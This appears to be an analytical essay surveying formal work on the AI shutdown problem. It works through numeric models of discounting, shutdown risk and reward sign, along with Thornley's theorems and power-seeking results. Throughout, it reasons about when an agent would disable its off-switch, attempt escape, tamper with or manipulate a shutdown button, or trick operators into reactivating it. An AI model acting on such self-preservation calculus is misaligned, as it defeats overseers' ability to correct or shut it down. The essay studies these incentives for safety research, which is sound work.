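Suppose an agent earns a reward of r per step and has a discount factor of ρ = 0.99. An attempt to disable its off switch would have a 60% chance of succeeding now and a 90% chance in 20 steps, and the agent will be shut down if the attempt fails. Trying now is worth 60r. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, waiting is worth 77r, because the agent keeps earning in the meantime and has an 82% chance of surviving until the better opportunity. If the risk is 10% per step, that chance falls to 12% and waiting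 is worth only 17r, so the agent tries immediately.

An earlier escape attempt isn't necessarily bad for the operators. The agent's overall chance of escaping control is 60% if it acts now and 74% if it waits at a 1% risk of shutdown, after accounting for the chance that it is shut down first or fails. But if it acts now, the operators have to deal with the attempt 20 steps earlier.

### When conduct changes the risk

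In Saklakov's model, the shutdown risk p stays the same whatever the agent does, until it chooses confrontation. In practice, operators who notice an agent copying itself or probing its off-switch would probably shut it down sooner. Suppose an agent with ρ = 0.99 faces a 5% risk per step. Removing that risk immediately and with certainty would be worth 83r to the agent. But if disabling the switch takes ten steps, and the operators' suspicions raise the risk to 20% per step during that time, the agent has only an 11% chance of finishing. Its value is about 14r if it tries and 17r if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone, even though the added danger is the attempt's only drawback.

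Compliance can also lower the risk. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, responds to Saklakov by describing an AI that wants to build its own industrial base away from Earth, perhaps on Mars. At first it would need precision parts from Earth's factories, so a conflict would cut off its supplies when it most needed them. As it becomes more self-sufficient, people have fewer ways to shut it down. Potapov argues that p, C and r would therefore all change over time and depend on the AI's strategy, and that being far-sighted could give it more reason to cooperate. The argument is qualitative, but Potapov suggests it could be formalized by adding the AI's degree of independence to the model.

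A simpler change to the model is enough to test the idea. Suppose an agent that complies faces a 1% risk of shutdown for 50 steps and no risk after that. It can also try to disable its switch now, and failure ends it. The table gives the chance of success that it needs before an attempt is worthwhile:

| ρ | Risk stays at 1% | Risk falls to zero after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 68% |
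| 0.999 | 9% | 61% |

As ρ approaches 1, the required chance falls to zero if the risk is permanent. If the risk is temporary, the required chance never falls below 60.5%, the agent's chance of surviving the 50 steps. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about whether it reaches the safe period, so it picks whichever route is more likely to get it there.

In this example, greater patience still makes the agent somewhat more willing to take a chance. Potapov's stronger claim, that patience can favor cooperation, holds if we add one more detail. Suppose the agent earns 2r per step once it is free of the risk, by either route, and that an immediate attempt has a 50% chance of success:

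| ρ | Value of trying now | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10r | 9.2r |
| 0.99 | 100r | 105r |
| 0.999 | 1,000r | 1,190r |

The impatient agent gambles because it doesn't want to wait 50 steps for the higher reward. The patient agents comply because a 60.5% chance of eventual freedom is better than an even chance now. An observer who assumed that patient agents are always the ones to resist would get this case backwards. (General theorems about patience need conditions that exclude such cases.)

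The reason the risk falls matters to the operators. If they shut the agent down less often because they have come to trust it, they still have a working switch, but in Potapov's scenario the risk falls because they are losing the ability to use one. The AI cooperates throughout, partly so that they can no longer shut it down, which someone trying to solve the shutdown problem would not want.

Cooperation may also not last if the AI loses less by confronting its operators as it grows more independent. At ρ = 0.99, removing a permanent 0.1% risk of shutdown is worth about 9r, compared with 50r for a 1% risk. The lower risk gives the AI less reason to confront its operators, but it will do so anyway if the loss from confrontation has meanwhile fallen from 60r to 5r.

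### Operators who respond

Operators will also raise or lower the risk of shutdown depending on what they expect the agent to do. Saklakov models this as a game in which humans either trust the AGI or try to shut it down first. If Δ is zero or positive, trust can't be part of a stable outcome, because the AGI has nothing to lose by betraying that trust. If Δ is negative, peace is possible. Saklakov mentions that the incentive Δ would increase if the AGI expected an attack, but keeps it fixed in the game.

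An agent's compliance is more fragile when its risk of shutdown can change. Suppose that an agent with ρ = 0.99 would lose 60r by disabling its off switch. At a 1% risk of shutdown, removing the risk is worth only 50r, so the agent complies. But if nervous operators raise the risk above about 1.5%, removing it becomes worth more than 60r, and their precaution gives the agent the motive they were worried about. Neither side's preferences have changed, so we can't determine from the agent's goals and patience alone whether it is safe.

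One possible remedy is to promise the agent that nobody will shut it down without good reason. Salib and Goldstein examine such a promise in a simple game between humans and AIs, with illustrative payoffs. By default, an AI gets 1,000 if both sides attack and 0 if only the humans do, so it should attack if it expects them to. With a legal right not to be shut down, it does better by obeying, which gets it 1,500 even though humans still make it work mostly for them. Humans get 3,500 from this arrangement but only 3,000 if they leave the AI alone to pursue its own goals, so they have no reason to change it either.

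Salib and Goldstein don't think the promise would work reliably. In their original game, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000. If that payoff falls to 3,999, both sides still do best by attacking in the default game, but no legal right can fix the problem. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, which is more than the total available. The AI might also doubt the promise, because humans give something up by keeping it and could later withdraw it. A promise that limits when operators may use the switch also gives up part of the control the switch was supposed to provide.

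Salib and Goldstein favor giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that both sides have something to gain from continued trade. In their example, a side that permanently defeats a peaceful opponent gets 10, while cooperation gives each side 4 per round. After three rounds of cooperation, each side has 12, which is more than 10. But cooperation is the better choice only if a side that attacks late can't also keep its earlier gains. Otherwise it could cooperate for two rounds, attack in the third and finish with 18.

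A relationship with no fixed last round avoids this problem. If an AI discounts by γ, endless cooperation is worth 4/(1 − γ), so it prefers cooperating to taking the 10 at every round if γ is above 0.6. Either impatience or a risk of shutdown can push γ below that level. With ρ = 0.99, cooperation is still better if the AI's chance of shutdown is below about 39% per round.

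## What does the agent count after it has ended?

An agent that discounts by its chance of survival counts everything after its end as zero. That zero is an assumption about what comes next. The agent compares it with what it expects to get by continuing, so the assumption can determine whether the agent avoids its end or seeks it.

Suppose we add a constant c to every reward. For an agent that runs forever and discounts by γ, every policy gains c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ), so its choices stay the same. An agent that doesn't discount but may end gains c for each step it lasts, so each policy gains c times its expected lifetime. If every policy carries the same risk of ending, this gain is also the same for all policies. If the agent can influence its risk, a positive c favors policies that keep it running and a negative c favors policies that end it.

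Suppose operators have a 10% chance of shutting an agent down after each reward, and the agent can pay 5 units once to cut this to 1%. Its expected lifetime is then 100 steps instead of 10. The table compares it with an impatient agent that has γ = 0.99 and expects to run forever whatever it does:

| Reward per step | May end, leaves the switch alone | May end, tampers | Impatient, leaves the switch alone | Impatient, tampers |
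|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| −1 | −10 | −105 | −100 | −105 |

The agent that may end tampers with its switch when it receives +1 per step. If a designer subtracts 2 from every reward, the agent leaves the switch alone, but it now prefers shutdown to continuing. It would give up as much as 9 units of reward to have someone press the button right after its next reward, because it would then lose 1 unit in total instead of 10. The impatient agent leaves the switch alone in both cases, since it would lose 5 units by tampering and gain nothing.

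### How rewards get the wrong sign

Designers shift rewards for reasons unrelated to shutdown. For example, learning is often faster when the average reward is close to zero. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, warn that in tasks that can end, subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes finishing as quickly as possible the agent's best policy, while adding a large enough constant makes it best to keep going.

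Their remedy is to treat the end as a state that the agent never leaves, with zero reward at every step, and to subtract b from those zeros too. This makes the end worth −b/(1 − γ), which is −200 for b = 2 and γ = 0.99. The value of every policy then falls by exactly 200, however long the run lasts. The formula requires γ to be below 1, so it doesn't work for the fully patient agent in the table. For undiscounted tasks, De Asis and colleagues subtract b only once, at the end of each run.

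The zero also causes trouble in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. Some methods train a second network to tell the agent's moves from the expert's, and reward the agent for moves that look like the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues point out that one common formula for this reward is always positive and another is always negative, while the end implicitly counts as zero.

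In Kostrikov and colleagues' example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. With the positive formula, these moves earn about 0.30 and 0.48, and moving back from the second state to the first earns about zero. At γ = 0.99, copying the expert earns a discounted total of 0.77, but going back once before finishing earns 1.06. If these rewards stayed fixed, moving back and forth forever would earn about 15. With the negative formula, agents tend to end the task early, which can look like skill if the task rewards speed. Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to also learn a reward for the end from the demonstrations.

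*DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for such algorithms, includes a pair of tasks to detect this bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. The first task gives a reward of +1 at every step and the second gives −1. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the second task and badly on the first, so a good score on only one of them is little evidence that it has learned what the expert wanted.

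Rewards learned from human judgments have a related problem. Suppose people compare pairs of equally long clips of an agent's behavior, and a program looks for rewards whose totals explain their choices. Adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the comparisons can't show whether a typical step is worth +1 or −1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) sets the reward after termination to zero, and acknowledges that this assumes people value that time at zero. Without this or a similar choice, an arbitrary constant could make the agent avoid or seek its end.

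*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) questions whether giving the end of a run a value of zero means "no information", and proposes deliberately setting that value too low. This makes sense for a robot whose runs usually end in a fall, but applied to shutdown, it would give the agent a stronger reason to resist.

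### Missing probability as death

The same zero appears in AIXI, the ideal learner for which Martin and colleagues interpret missing probability as a chance of death. Their Theorem 5 shows what value this gives to dying:

1. Take an environment in which the probabilities of the next observation add up to 0.99.
2. Build a second environment with the same probabilities, but use the missing 0.01 as the chance of entering a death state. The agent can never leave this state, and it pays zero at every step.
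3. The value of a policy is the sum of its discounted rewards, each multiplied by the probability of the history that leads to it. Histories without death have the same probability in both environments, and time spent in the death state adds only zeros.

Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments. The agent acts as if death were worth zero, even though nobody specified that value. As AIXI survives, it lowers its estimate of its risk of death, but it still values death at zero.

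Theorems 7 and 8 concern an agent that knows its true environment and can take an action that means certain, immediate death. In Theorem 7, rewards are bounded and never negative. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. That value must be positive, so the agent won't choose to die. In Theorem 8, rewards are bounded and always negative. Surviving is then always worth less than death, which has a value of zero, so the agent chooses to die. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

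Neither theorem covers smaller risks. An agent with positive rewards may accept a 10% chance of death for a large enough reward. An agent whose rewards can be positive or negative prefers certain death if it expects a negative total from continuing.

### Negative rewards as a safeguard

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a tripwire. As long as an agent can't influence its lifetime, making its rewards negative by subtracting a constant doesn't change its choices, so it could work on its tasks as usual. If it became capable enough to end itself, it would do so instead of improving itself further. Other tripwires require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a very capable agent might find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards would have no reason to look for a way around its tripwire. Martin and colleagues concede that such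 an agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop the idea into an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. In one example, its shutdown button is in a safe locked by cryptographic codes, and its operators offer it access to the button in exchange for completing tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down. The barrier is meant to keep the AI useful. Without one, according to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working.

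Goldstein and Robinson suggest training the AI with a large reward for pressing the shutdown button. They recognize that the AI might come to value the pressing itself and disable the button so that pressing it no longer causes shutdown. Negative rewards might avoid this, because the agent would gain only by ending. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which an agent that is supposed to shut down learns to value steps towards shutdown and stays on to keep taking them.

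An agent that wants to end can still choose a harmful way to do it. Goldstein and Robinson worry that it might destroy itself with a bomb that also kills many people, or that it might regard all its copies as itself and try to destroy them too. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that it might first create other powerful AIs to make sure its shutdown succeeds, or delay while it rearranges the world to suit its plan. People could also come to depend on an AI for years before it finds a way to end itself.

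Conitzer proposes two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. An AI with any dangerous ability should be able to escape the inner one and reach a simple off-button, but the outer one should be as hard to escape as possible. For instance, the operators could shut the AI down as soon as anyone visits a particular website, so an AI with unrestricted internet access could end itself immediately. Conitzer acknowledges that designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability and that people might respond to each shutdown by making the next one harder.

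If operators can restart an agent that loses 1 unit per step, it has a reason to make a restart impossible, because its losses would resume. It could do this by destroying its own code or by harming the people who could restart it. The possibility of such harm counts against Goldstein and Robinson's expectation that an agent that wants permanent shutdown will be safer than one that wants temporary shutdown, which might set up defenses to protect itself while it is off.

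### Missing probability as ignorance

The alternative from Wyeth and Hutter is to treat missing probability as ignorance. AIXI's probabilities can fall short of 1 because some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of these programs and remove them. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. Under their reading, the agent has a whole set of possible probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability, and judges each policy by the worst of them. (The resulting value is known as a Choquet integral.)

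If zero is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is zero forever, so both readings give every policy the same value. They can differ when the lowest reward isn't zero. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first row below gives their values for always choosing one action, and the others follow from their definitions:

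| Rewards | Missing probability means | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Death, worth 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 0 | 1/3 |

When missing probability means death, subtracting 1 from both rewards makes the risky policy better than the safe one. When it means ignorance, the risky policy is already better before the subtraction and stays better after it, because the value of the worst continuation falls along with the rewards. Under this second interpretation, adding a constant to the rewards changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it can't reverse a choice.

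Theorem 8 also fails under this reading. If all rewards are negative, the missing probability counts as receiving the lowest reward at every later step. No outcome is worse, so the agent has no reason to seek its own end, and negative rewards no longer work as a tripwire.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Another option is to ignore programs that have stopped making predictions and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In their example, this makes the risky policy worth 2 because the calculation leaves out the risk. But if the interaction actually ends half the time, an agent that always takes the risky action collects only 2/3 on average, so the death reading seems better for an agent with a real off-switch.

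Wyeth and Hutter also consider agents that can assign a utility to any history, including one that stops. For these agents, the utility of a history that stops can be zero or some other value.

### Goals that outlast the agent

Suppose an agent wants a forest to thrive even after the agent is shut down. The forest is worth 1 unit per step if the agent tends it and 0.9 if not. If operators shut the agent down, the only loss is the 0.1 units per step that the agent contributed.

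Let u be the value per step without the agent and d the amount that it adds while running. With pure time preference ρ and shutdown probability p, the total value is

u/(1 − ρ) + d/(1 − ρ(1 − p)).

The risk of shutdown affects only the second term. With ρ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the total is 95. Removing the risk would raise it to 100, so the agent would give up at most 5 units to remove it. An agent that earns 1 per step and counts nothing after shutdown would give up about 50. Adding a constant to the forest's value at every step, before and after shutdown, adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it doesn't change what the agent does.

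The agent's reason to resist depends on what it expects to happen after it stops:

| After shutdown | Value per step after shutdown | Most it would pay to remove a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| The forest dies | 0 | 50 |
| The forest does slightly worse | 0.9 | 5 |
| Another agent does equally well | 1 | 0 |
| Another agent does better | 1.1 | Nothing; it would pay up to 5 to keep the risk |
| The operators do lasting damage | −1 | 100 |

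An agent that cares about the world can resist shutdown either more or less than one that cares only about its own rewards. If it expects a better successor, it would rather be shut down. If it expects its operators to do lasting damage, then to avoid shutdown it would give up twice as much as an agent that counts nothing after its end.

A theorem by Thornley compares whole futures in this way. As Thorstad explains it, under certain conditions an agent will try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers the future it predicts without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the future it predicts after one. Thorstad also reports that DeepMind's interpretability team eliminated resistance in three models by telling them that a more capable system would replace them. This fits the fourth row of the table, but the models may instead have complied because the request came with a clear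 reason.

A shutdown request can change the agent's estimate of d. Thorstad argues that such a request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, at least for an agent that cares about what people want. Suppose the forest agent learns from a request that there is a 5% chance it is spreading a disease that does 3 units of harm per step. Its expected contribution falls from 0.1 to 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 3, or −0.055, so it should comply. But if the agent wants to plant trees over a town, its operators may be shutting it down because they understand its goal. The request then suggests that they will cut the trees down, which gives the agent a stronger reason to resist.

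Conitzer quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If an agent only wants its owner to have coffee, how much it loses from shutdown depends on who else might fetch it. If the coffee has a 99% chance of arriving with the agent running and a 60% chance without it, shutdown lowers the chance by 39 percentage points. Once the owner has the coffee, shutdown makes almost no difference to the agent's goal.

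Even a slight reason to avoid shutdown matters if resisting takes little effort. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that is 99.999% sure it has made the thousand paperclips it wanted, but keeps using resources to become surer. While it can still raise the probability of success even slightly, it has some reason to stay on.

An agent that cares about what happens after it ends also has more reason to influence what happens then. Conitzer considers keeping an AI completely isolated while it runs and reading its work only after shutting it down. The AI might design the work to trick people into reactivating it. An agent that counted nothing after shutdown would have no reason to try this trick unless it thought somebody might look earlier, but an agent with a goal in the world could have a reason even if it was certain that nobody would look until it was off. Such an agent might also leave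 instructions or start copies of itself, so its operators would need to check what it had left behind as well as switch it off.

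## Do more patient agents resist shutdown more?

Most of the agents described so far would give up more to stay on if they were more patient. But a more patient agent gives more weight to future losses as well as future gains, so if it expects losses, it will give up more to bring about its shutdown. Thornley's three theorems, the best-known proofs on this subject, cover a wider class of agents than those that maximize expected reward.

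### Prevent, leave or cause

Thornley begins with a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which an agent has three options. It can *leave* the shutdown button alone and expect a press at the next step with probability g. It can try to *prevent* a press, which lowers that probability to f, or try to *cause* one, which raises it to h. A press shuts the agent down immediately. The agent gives up nothing by taking any of these actions, and its choice changes only the probability of a press, not what happens after it.

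The First Theorem has six conditions, which amount to the following:

- The agent's preferences are stable. Its ranking of two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do after each action.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better, and doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes it ranks equally.
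- It has no objection to manipulating the button as such. Two futures that differ only in whether it tried to do so are equally good. Thornley calls this Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers a future with a press to one without, or the reverse, will reliably act on that preference by causing or preventing a press. Even a slight preference is enough, because manipulation here requires no sacrifice. How much the agent would give up matters only when manipulation requires the agent to sacrifice something.

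An agent could escape the First Theorem by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that this is difficult for a useful agent. The theorem assumes *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's proposed remedy gives up this condition. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a short run to 2 in a long one. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. That allows at most 6 ties among the 36 possible pairs, so the agent has a preference between runs of different lengths in at least 30. A real agent might not rank its runs so neatly, but Thornley argues that any agent with many preferences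 between runs of the same length will also have many between runs of different lengths.

### How patience enters

Manipulating a real button takes time, energy and computing power. The Third Theorem covers agents that have to use these resources to manipulate the button. Thornley writes each run as a list of utilities, which measure how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. The list ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means a utility of 6 at the first step, 2 at the second, and a button press at the third.

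A *perfectly patient* agent is indifferent between any two lists that contain the same utilities in a different order, such as ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩. For less patient agents, Thornley defines patience through two trades. Take a run with utility i at an early step and j at a later one. The agent is patient about these two steps if

1. it would give up e at the early step to gain ke at the later one, so it prefers ⟨…, i − e, …, j + ke, …⟩ to ⟨…, i, …, j, …⟩, and
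2. it would not accept an extra e at the early step in return for losing le at the later one, so it prefers ⟨…, i, …, j, …⟩ to ⟨…, i + e, …, j − le, …⟩.

The more patient the agent is, the smaller k and l can be. If the steps are n apart and the agent discounts exponentially, k and l must both be greater than 1/ρⁿ. For steps 20 apart, this bound is 1.22 at ρ = 0.99 and 2.79 at ρ = 0.95.

The relevant number is ρ, not γ, because each list already specifies when shutdown happens, so there is no shutdown risk left to discount for. An agent that has no pure time preference but expects a 5% chance of shutdown per step has γ = 0.95, yet it is perfectly patient in Thornley's sense.

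The proof of the theorem compares the run ⟨…, i, …, j, …⟩ with ⟨…, i, …, shutdown⟩, which is identical until the shutdown button is pressed at the later step.

- If the agent likes continuing at least as much as shutdown, it must prefer ⟨…, i − e, …, j + ke, …⟩ to shutdown, because the first trade improves on continuing. It will therefore give up e at the early step to *prevent* the press.
- If the agent likes shutdown at least as much as continuing, it must prefer shutdown to ⟨…, i + e, …, j − le, …⟩, because the second trade makes continuing worse. It will therefore give up e at the early step to *cause* the press.

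Completeness implies that at least one of these cases applies, and both apply if the agent is exactly indifferent. For a fixed gain or loss at the later step, a more patient agent will give up a larger e.

Suppose the fact-discovering agent prefers 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1. Thornley considers this a low standard of usefulness, and any exponential discounter with ρ above 0.495 meets it. If the agent also regards shutdown itself as neither good nor bad, it will give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2. With ρ = 0.99, it would give up as many as 99.

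The theorem compares making a sacrifice to keep running with making none and certainly being shut down. It doesn't cover agents that might survive by complying, so it is consistent with the earlier example, in which a patient agent complied and waited for its risk to disappear while an impatient one gambled on an escape.

### When patience favors shutdown

If an agent assigns shutdown a value of zero and none of its later rewards are negative, greater patience (a higher ρ) can only increase the value of continuing, so it makes preventing shutdown more attractive. If the agent instead expects a loss at every later step, greater patience makes shutdown more attractive.

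When an agent expects both gains and losses, patience can reverse its preference about shutdown. Suppose it expects to gain 1 unit per step for ten steps and then lose 1 per step forever. At ρ = 0.9 this future is worth about 3 units, so the agent has a weak reason to prevent shutdown. At ρ = 0.99 it is worth about −81, so the agent has a strong reason to cause shutdown. The preference reverses at ρ ≈ 0.933. If the losses come before the gains, the impatient agent is the one that wants to shut down.

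### Optimal policies near γ = 1

Thornley's theorems take an agent's preferences as given. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead fix an environment and ask what is optimal for most reward functions an agent in it could have. By their definition, a claim holds for most reward functions if, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many arrangements of those rewards among the states support the claim as oppose it.

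Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. Like every other state, it gets one of the rewards, not necessarily zero, and the agent then receives that reward at every later step.

Suppose an agent can either shut down at once or walk through a corridor of ten states to three rooms and stay forever in whichever one it likes. Each state has a different reward. If the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, the rewards in the corridor don't matter, and shutdown is best only when it has the highest reward of the four final states. That happens in a quarter of the ways to assign the rewards to the states. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state, so it compares shutdown with the first state of the corridor, and shutdown is best in half of the assignments.

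Turner and colleagues prove a general version of the result for average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. When an agent could remain in any of several states, policies that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any particular one. Shutdown is one such state, so these policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. An agent that maximizes average reward should therefore avoid dying immediately for most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's score.

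Turner and colleagues also prove a result for every γ, but it requires an exact symmetry. Everything the agent could do after one action, including the timing, must have a matching copy among the things it could do after the other. The corridor breaks this symmetry. Suppose one of the example's fifteen states has a reward of −1 and the rest have 0. For any γ below 1, shutdown is better in the ten arrangements that put the −1 in the corridor, worse in the one that puts it on shutdown, and equally good in the other four. Shutdown is therefore better in most arrangements, even at γ = 0.999. With average reward, a single loss in the corridor doesn't change the average over an endless future, so shutdown is worse in the one arrangement that puts the −1 on it and equally good in the rest.

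The result about shutdown therefore doesn't automatically extend to discount factors (γ) near 1, and Turner and colleagues leave that connection to future work. They prove that their measure of power, roughly an agent's average ability to achieve different goals, changes continuously as γ approaches 1. An action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. They only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

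### Do real agents meet the conditions?

Thorstad argues that the First Theorem leaves out the shutdown request. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's setting describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. A request to shut down can change which futures the agent considers equally good, as well as its beliefs about whether continuing is dangerous. An agent that respects human preferences will prefer a future in which it complies with a request to one in which it interferes with the same request, even if everything afterwards is identical. It then violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it.

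Thornley anticipates part of this objection and doubts that designers could rely on training an agent to dislike manipulation. The dislike might be too narrow, since an agent that has learned not to block the button could still mislead its operators, threaten them, recruit another agent to help, or build a decoy button. It might also be too weak to hold when the agent has an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this specific dislike only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. This is a much stronger assumption than saying the agent won't always do what people want. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which isn't perfectly obedient but won't eat its owner.

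The effect of a request on an agent's beliefs may be hard to predict. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI that each have private information, and finds that giving either of them more information can either increase or decrease how much the AI defers to the human.

Thorstad's objection seems right about the First Theorem, but it has less force against the Third, which doesn't require the agent to be indifferent to manipulation. If the agent's dislike of manipulation works like a loss of utility, a patient agent may accept that loss to gain more reward later. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step and dislikes disabling its shutdown switch as much as losing 20 units. It learns that its operators will shut it down right after its next reward. At ρ = 0.95 it stands to lose 19 units, so it leaves the switch alone. At ρ = 0.99 it stands to lose 99, so it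 disables the switch. To restrain the agent at every level of patience, the dislike would have to outweigh any amount of later reward.

### From most reward functions to a trained agent

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect counts of reward functions to training. As Thorstad explains their argument, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the right behavior in training. The agent then reaches a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. If a reward function favors shutdown, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. The new function favors continuing if γ is high enough. It has to be high because the agent may need time to reach the other state. Both functions fit the training, so the agent is equally likely to have learned either. The more states there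 are to swap with, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely, because modern systems generalize from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it never encountered one in training.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar objection against Turner and colleagues. An agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was unlikely to have had those values swapped. There are many other ways to harm her, and each adds to the number of rearrangements that favor harm, but this hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime.

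Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the designer represents shutdown. Suppose the designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has seven states in the corridor example, it contains the best of the ten final states in 70% of the arrangements, so an agent that maximizes average reward would usually go there. Teaching agents about Dreamland would then be an easy way to make them safe. But if a capable agent would recognize that Dreamland's states are all much the same, the number of available states is a poor guide to what it will do. This is a strong objection to counting, but representing shutdown as a single state isn't arbitrary, because an agent that is off can't choose between states.

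Turner and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They note that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify good ones, and that trained agents rarely behave optimally in complex environments. They still expect their main conclusions to generalize, and warn that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

These objections weaken the prediction that trained agents will resist shutdown, but they don't affect a comparison between two agents that have the same goals and differ only in patience. If those goals lead both agents to expect only gains from continuing, the more patient one loses more by shutting down, even if such goals are rare.

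### Is an impatient agent safer?

If patience gives an agent more reason to resist shutdown, designers could try to make agents impatient. Thornley suggests rewarding them less for later achievements and considers the approach promising, but points out that impatience also makes an agent less useful. An impatient agent also favors quick gains, including harmful ones.

Suppose an agent can take a harmful shortcut that yields 5 units now or do honest work that yields 12 units after 20 steps. At γ = 0.95, the honest work is worth 4.3 units now, so the agent takes the shortcut. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 9.8, so the agent does the work. The choice changes at γ ≈ 0.957.

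For an agent whose discounting comes entirely from impatience, γ equals ρ. The last column of this table assumes that the agent also earns 1 unit per step and learns that someone will press its button right after its next reward:

| ρ | Value of the honest work | Choice | Most it would give up to prevent the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | Shortcut | 9 |
| 0.95 | 4.3 | Shortcut | 19 |
| 0.96 | 5.3 | Honest work | 24 |
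| 0.99 | 9.8 | Honest work | 99 |
| 0.999 | 11.8 | Honest work | 999 |

If preventing the press takes 50 units, an agent with ρ between 0.957 and 0.980 does the honest work and leaves the button alone. If it takes only 10, no value of ρ leads the agent to do both. The agent leaves the button alone only if ρ is below about 0.909, where it takes the shortcut. Between 0.909 and 0.957, it takes the shortcut and also prevents the press.

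Longer tasks make the problem harder. If the honest work takes 100 steps, ρ has to be above 0.991, and the agent will prevent the press unless doing so means giving up at least 114 units. For 1,000 steps, the minimum is about 1,140 units, and in this example it grows roughly in proportion to the length of the work. A step is the time between two of the agent's actions, so an hour of work is 3,600 steps for an agent that acts once a second. Thornley concludes that the key question is whether people can keep the actual loss from manipulation above what a useful agent would accept.

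Impatient agents are also harder to deter. Suppose operators respond to a harmful act by shutting the agent down right after its next reward. If the agent receives 1 unit of reward per step, it will commit the act for a gain of more than 19 units when ρ = 0.95, but only for a gain of more than 99 when ρ = 0.99.

### Why the reason for haste matters

An agent with γ = 0.95 takes the shortcut whether it is impatient or expects a 5% chance of shutdown at each step. In the second case, the agent may be fully patient, with ρ = 1, but it expects only a 36% chance of still running when the reward for the honest work arrives.

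A credible promise to keep the second agent running for those 20 steps raises the value of the work from 4.3 to 12, so the agent no longer takes the shortcut. The same promise has no effect on the impatient agent, which never expected a shutdown. Its designers would have to change its preferences or bring the reward forward. For example, if they divide the 12 units equally over the 20 steps, the work is worth 7.3 at γ = 0.95. Spreading out the reward therefore works for both agents, as long as the designers can check that the agent is making honest progress.

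Reassurance has a drawback for operators because it gives the agent more to lose from an unexpected shutdown. If they permanently lower the second agent's risk from 5% to 1% per step, the honest work is worth 9.8. But with 1 unit per step, the agent would then lose 99 units instead of 19 if someone shut it down right after its next reward.

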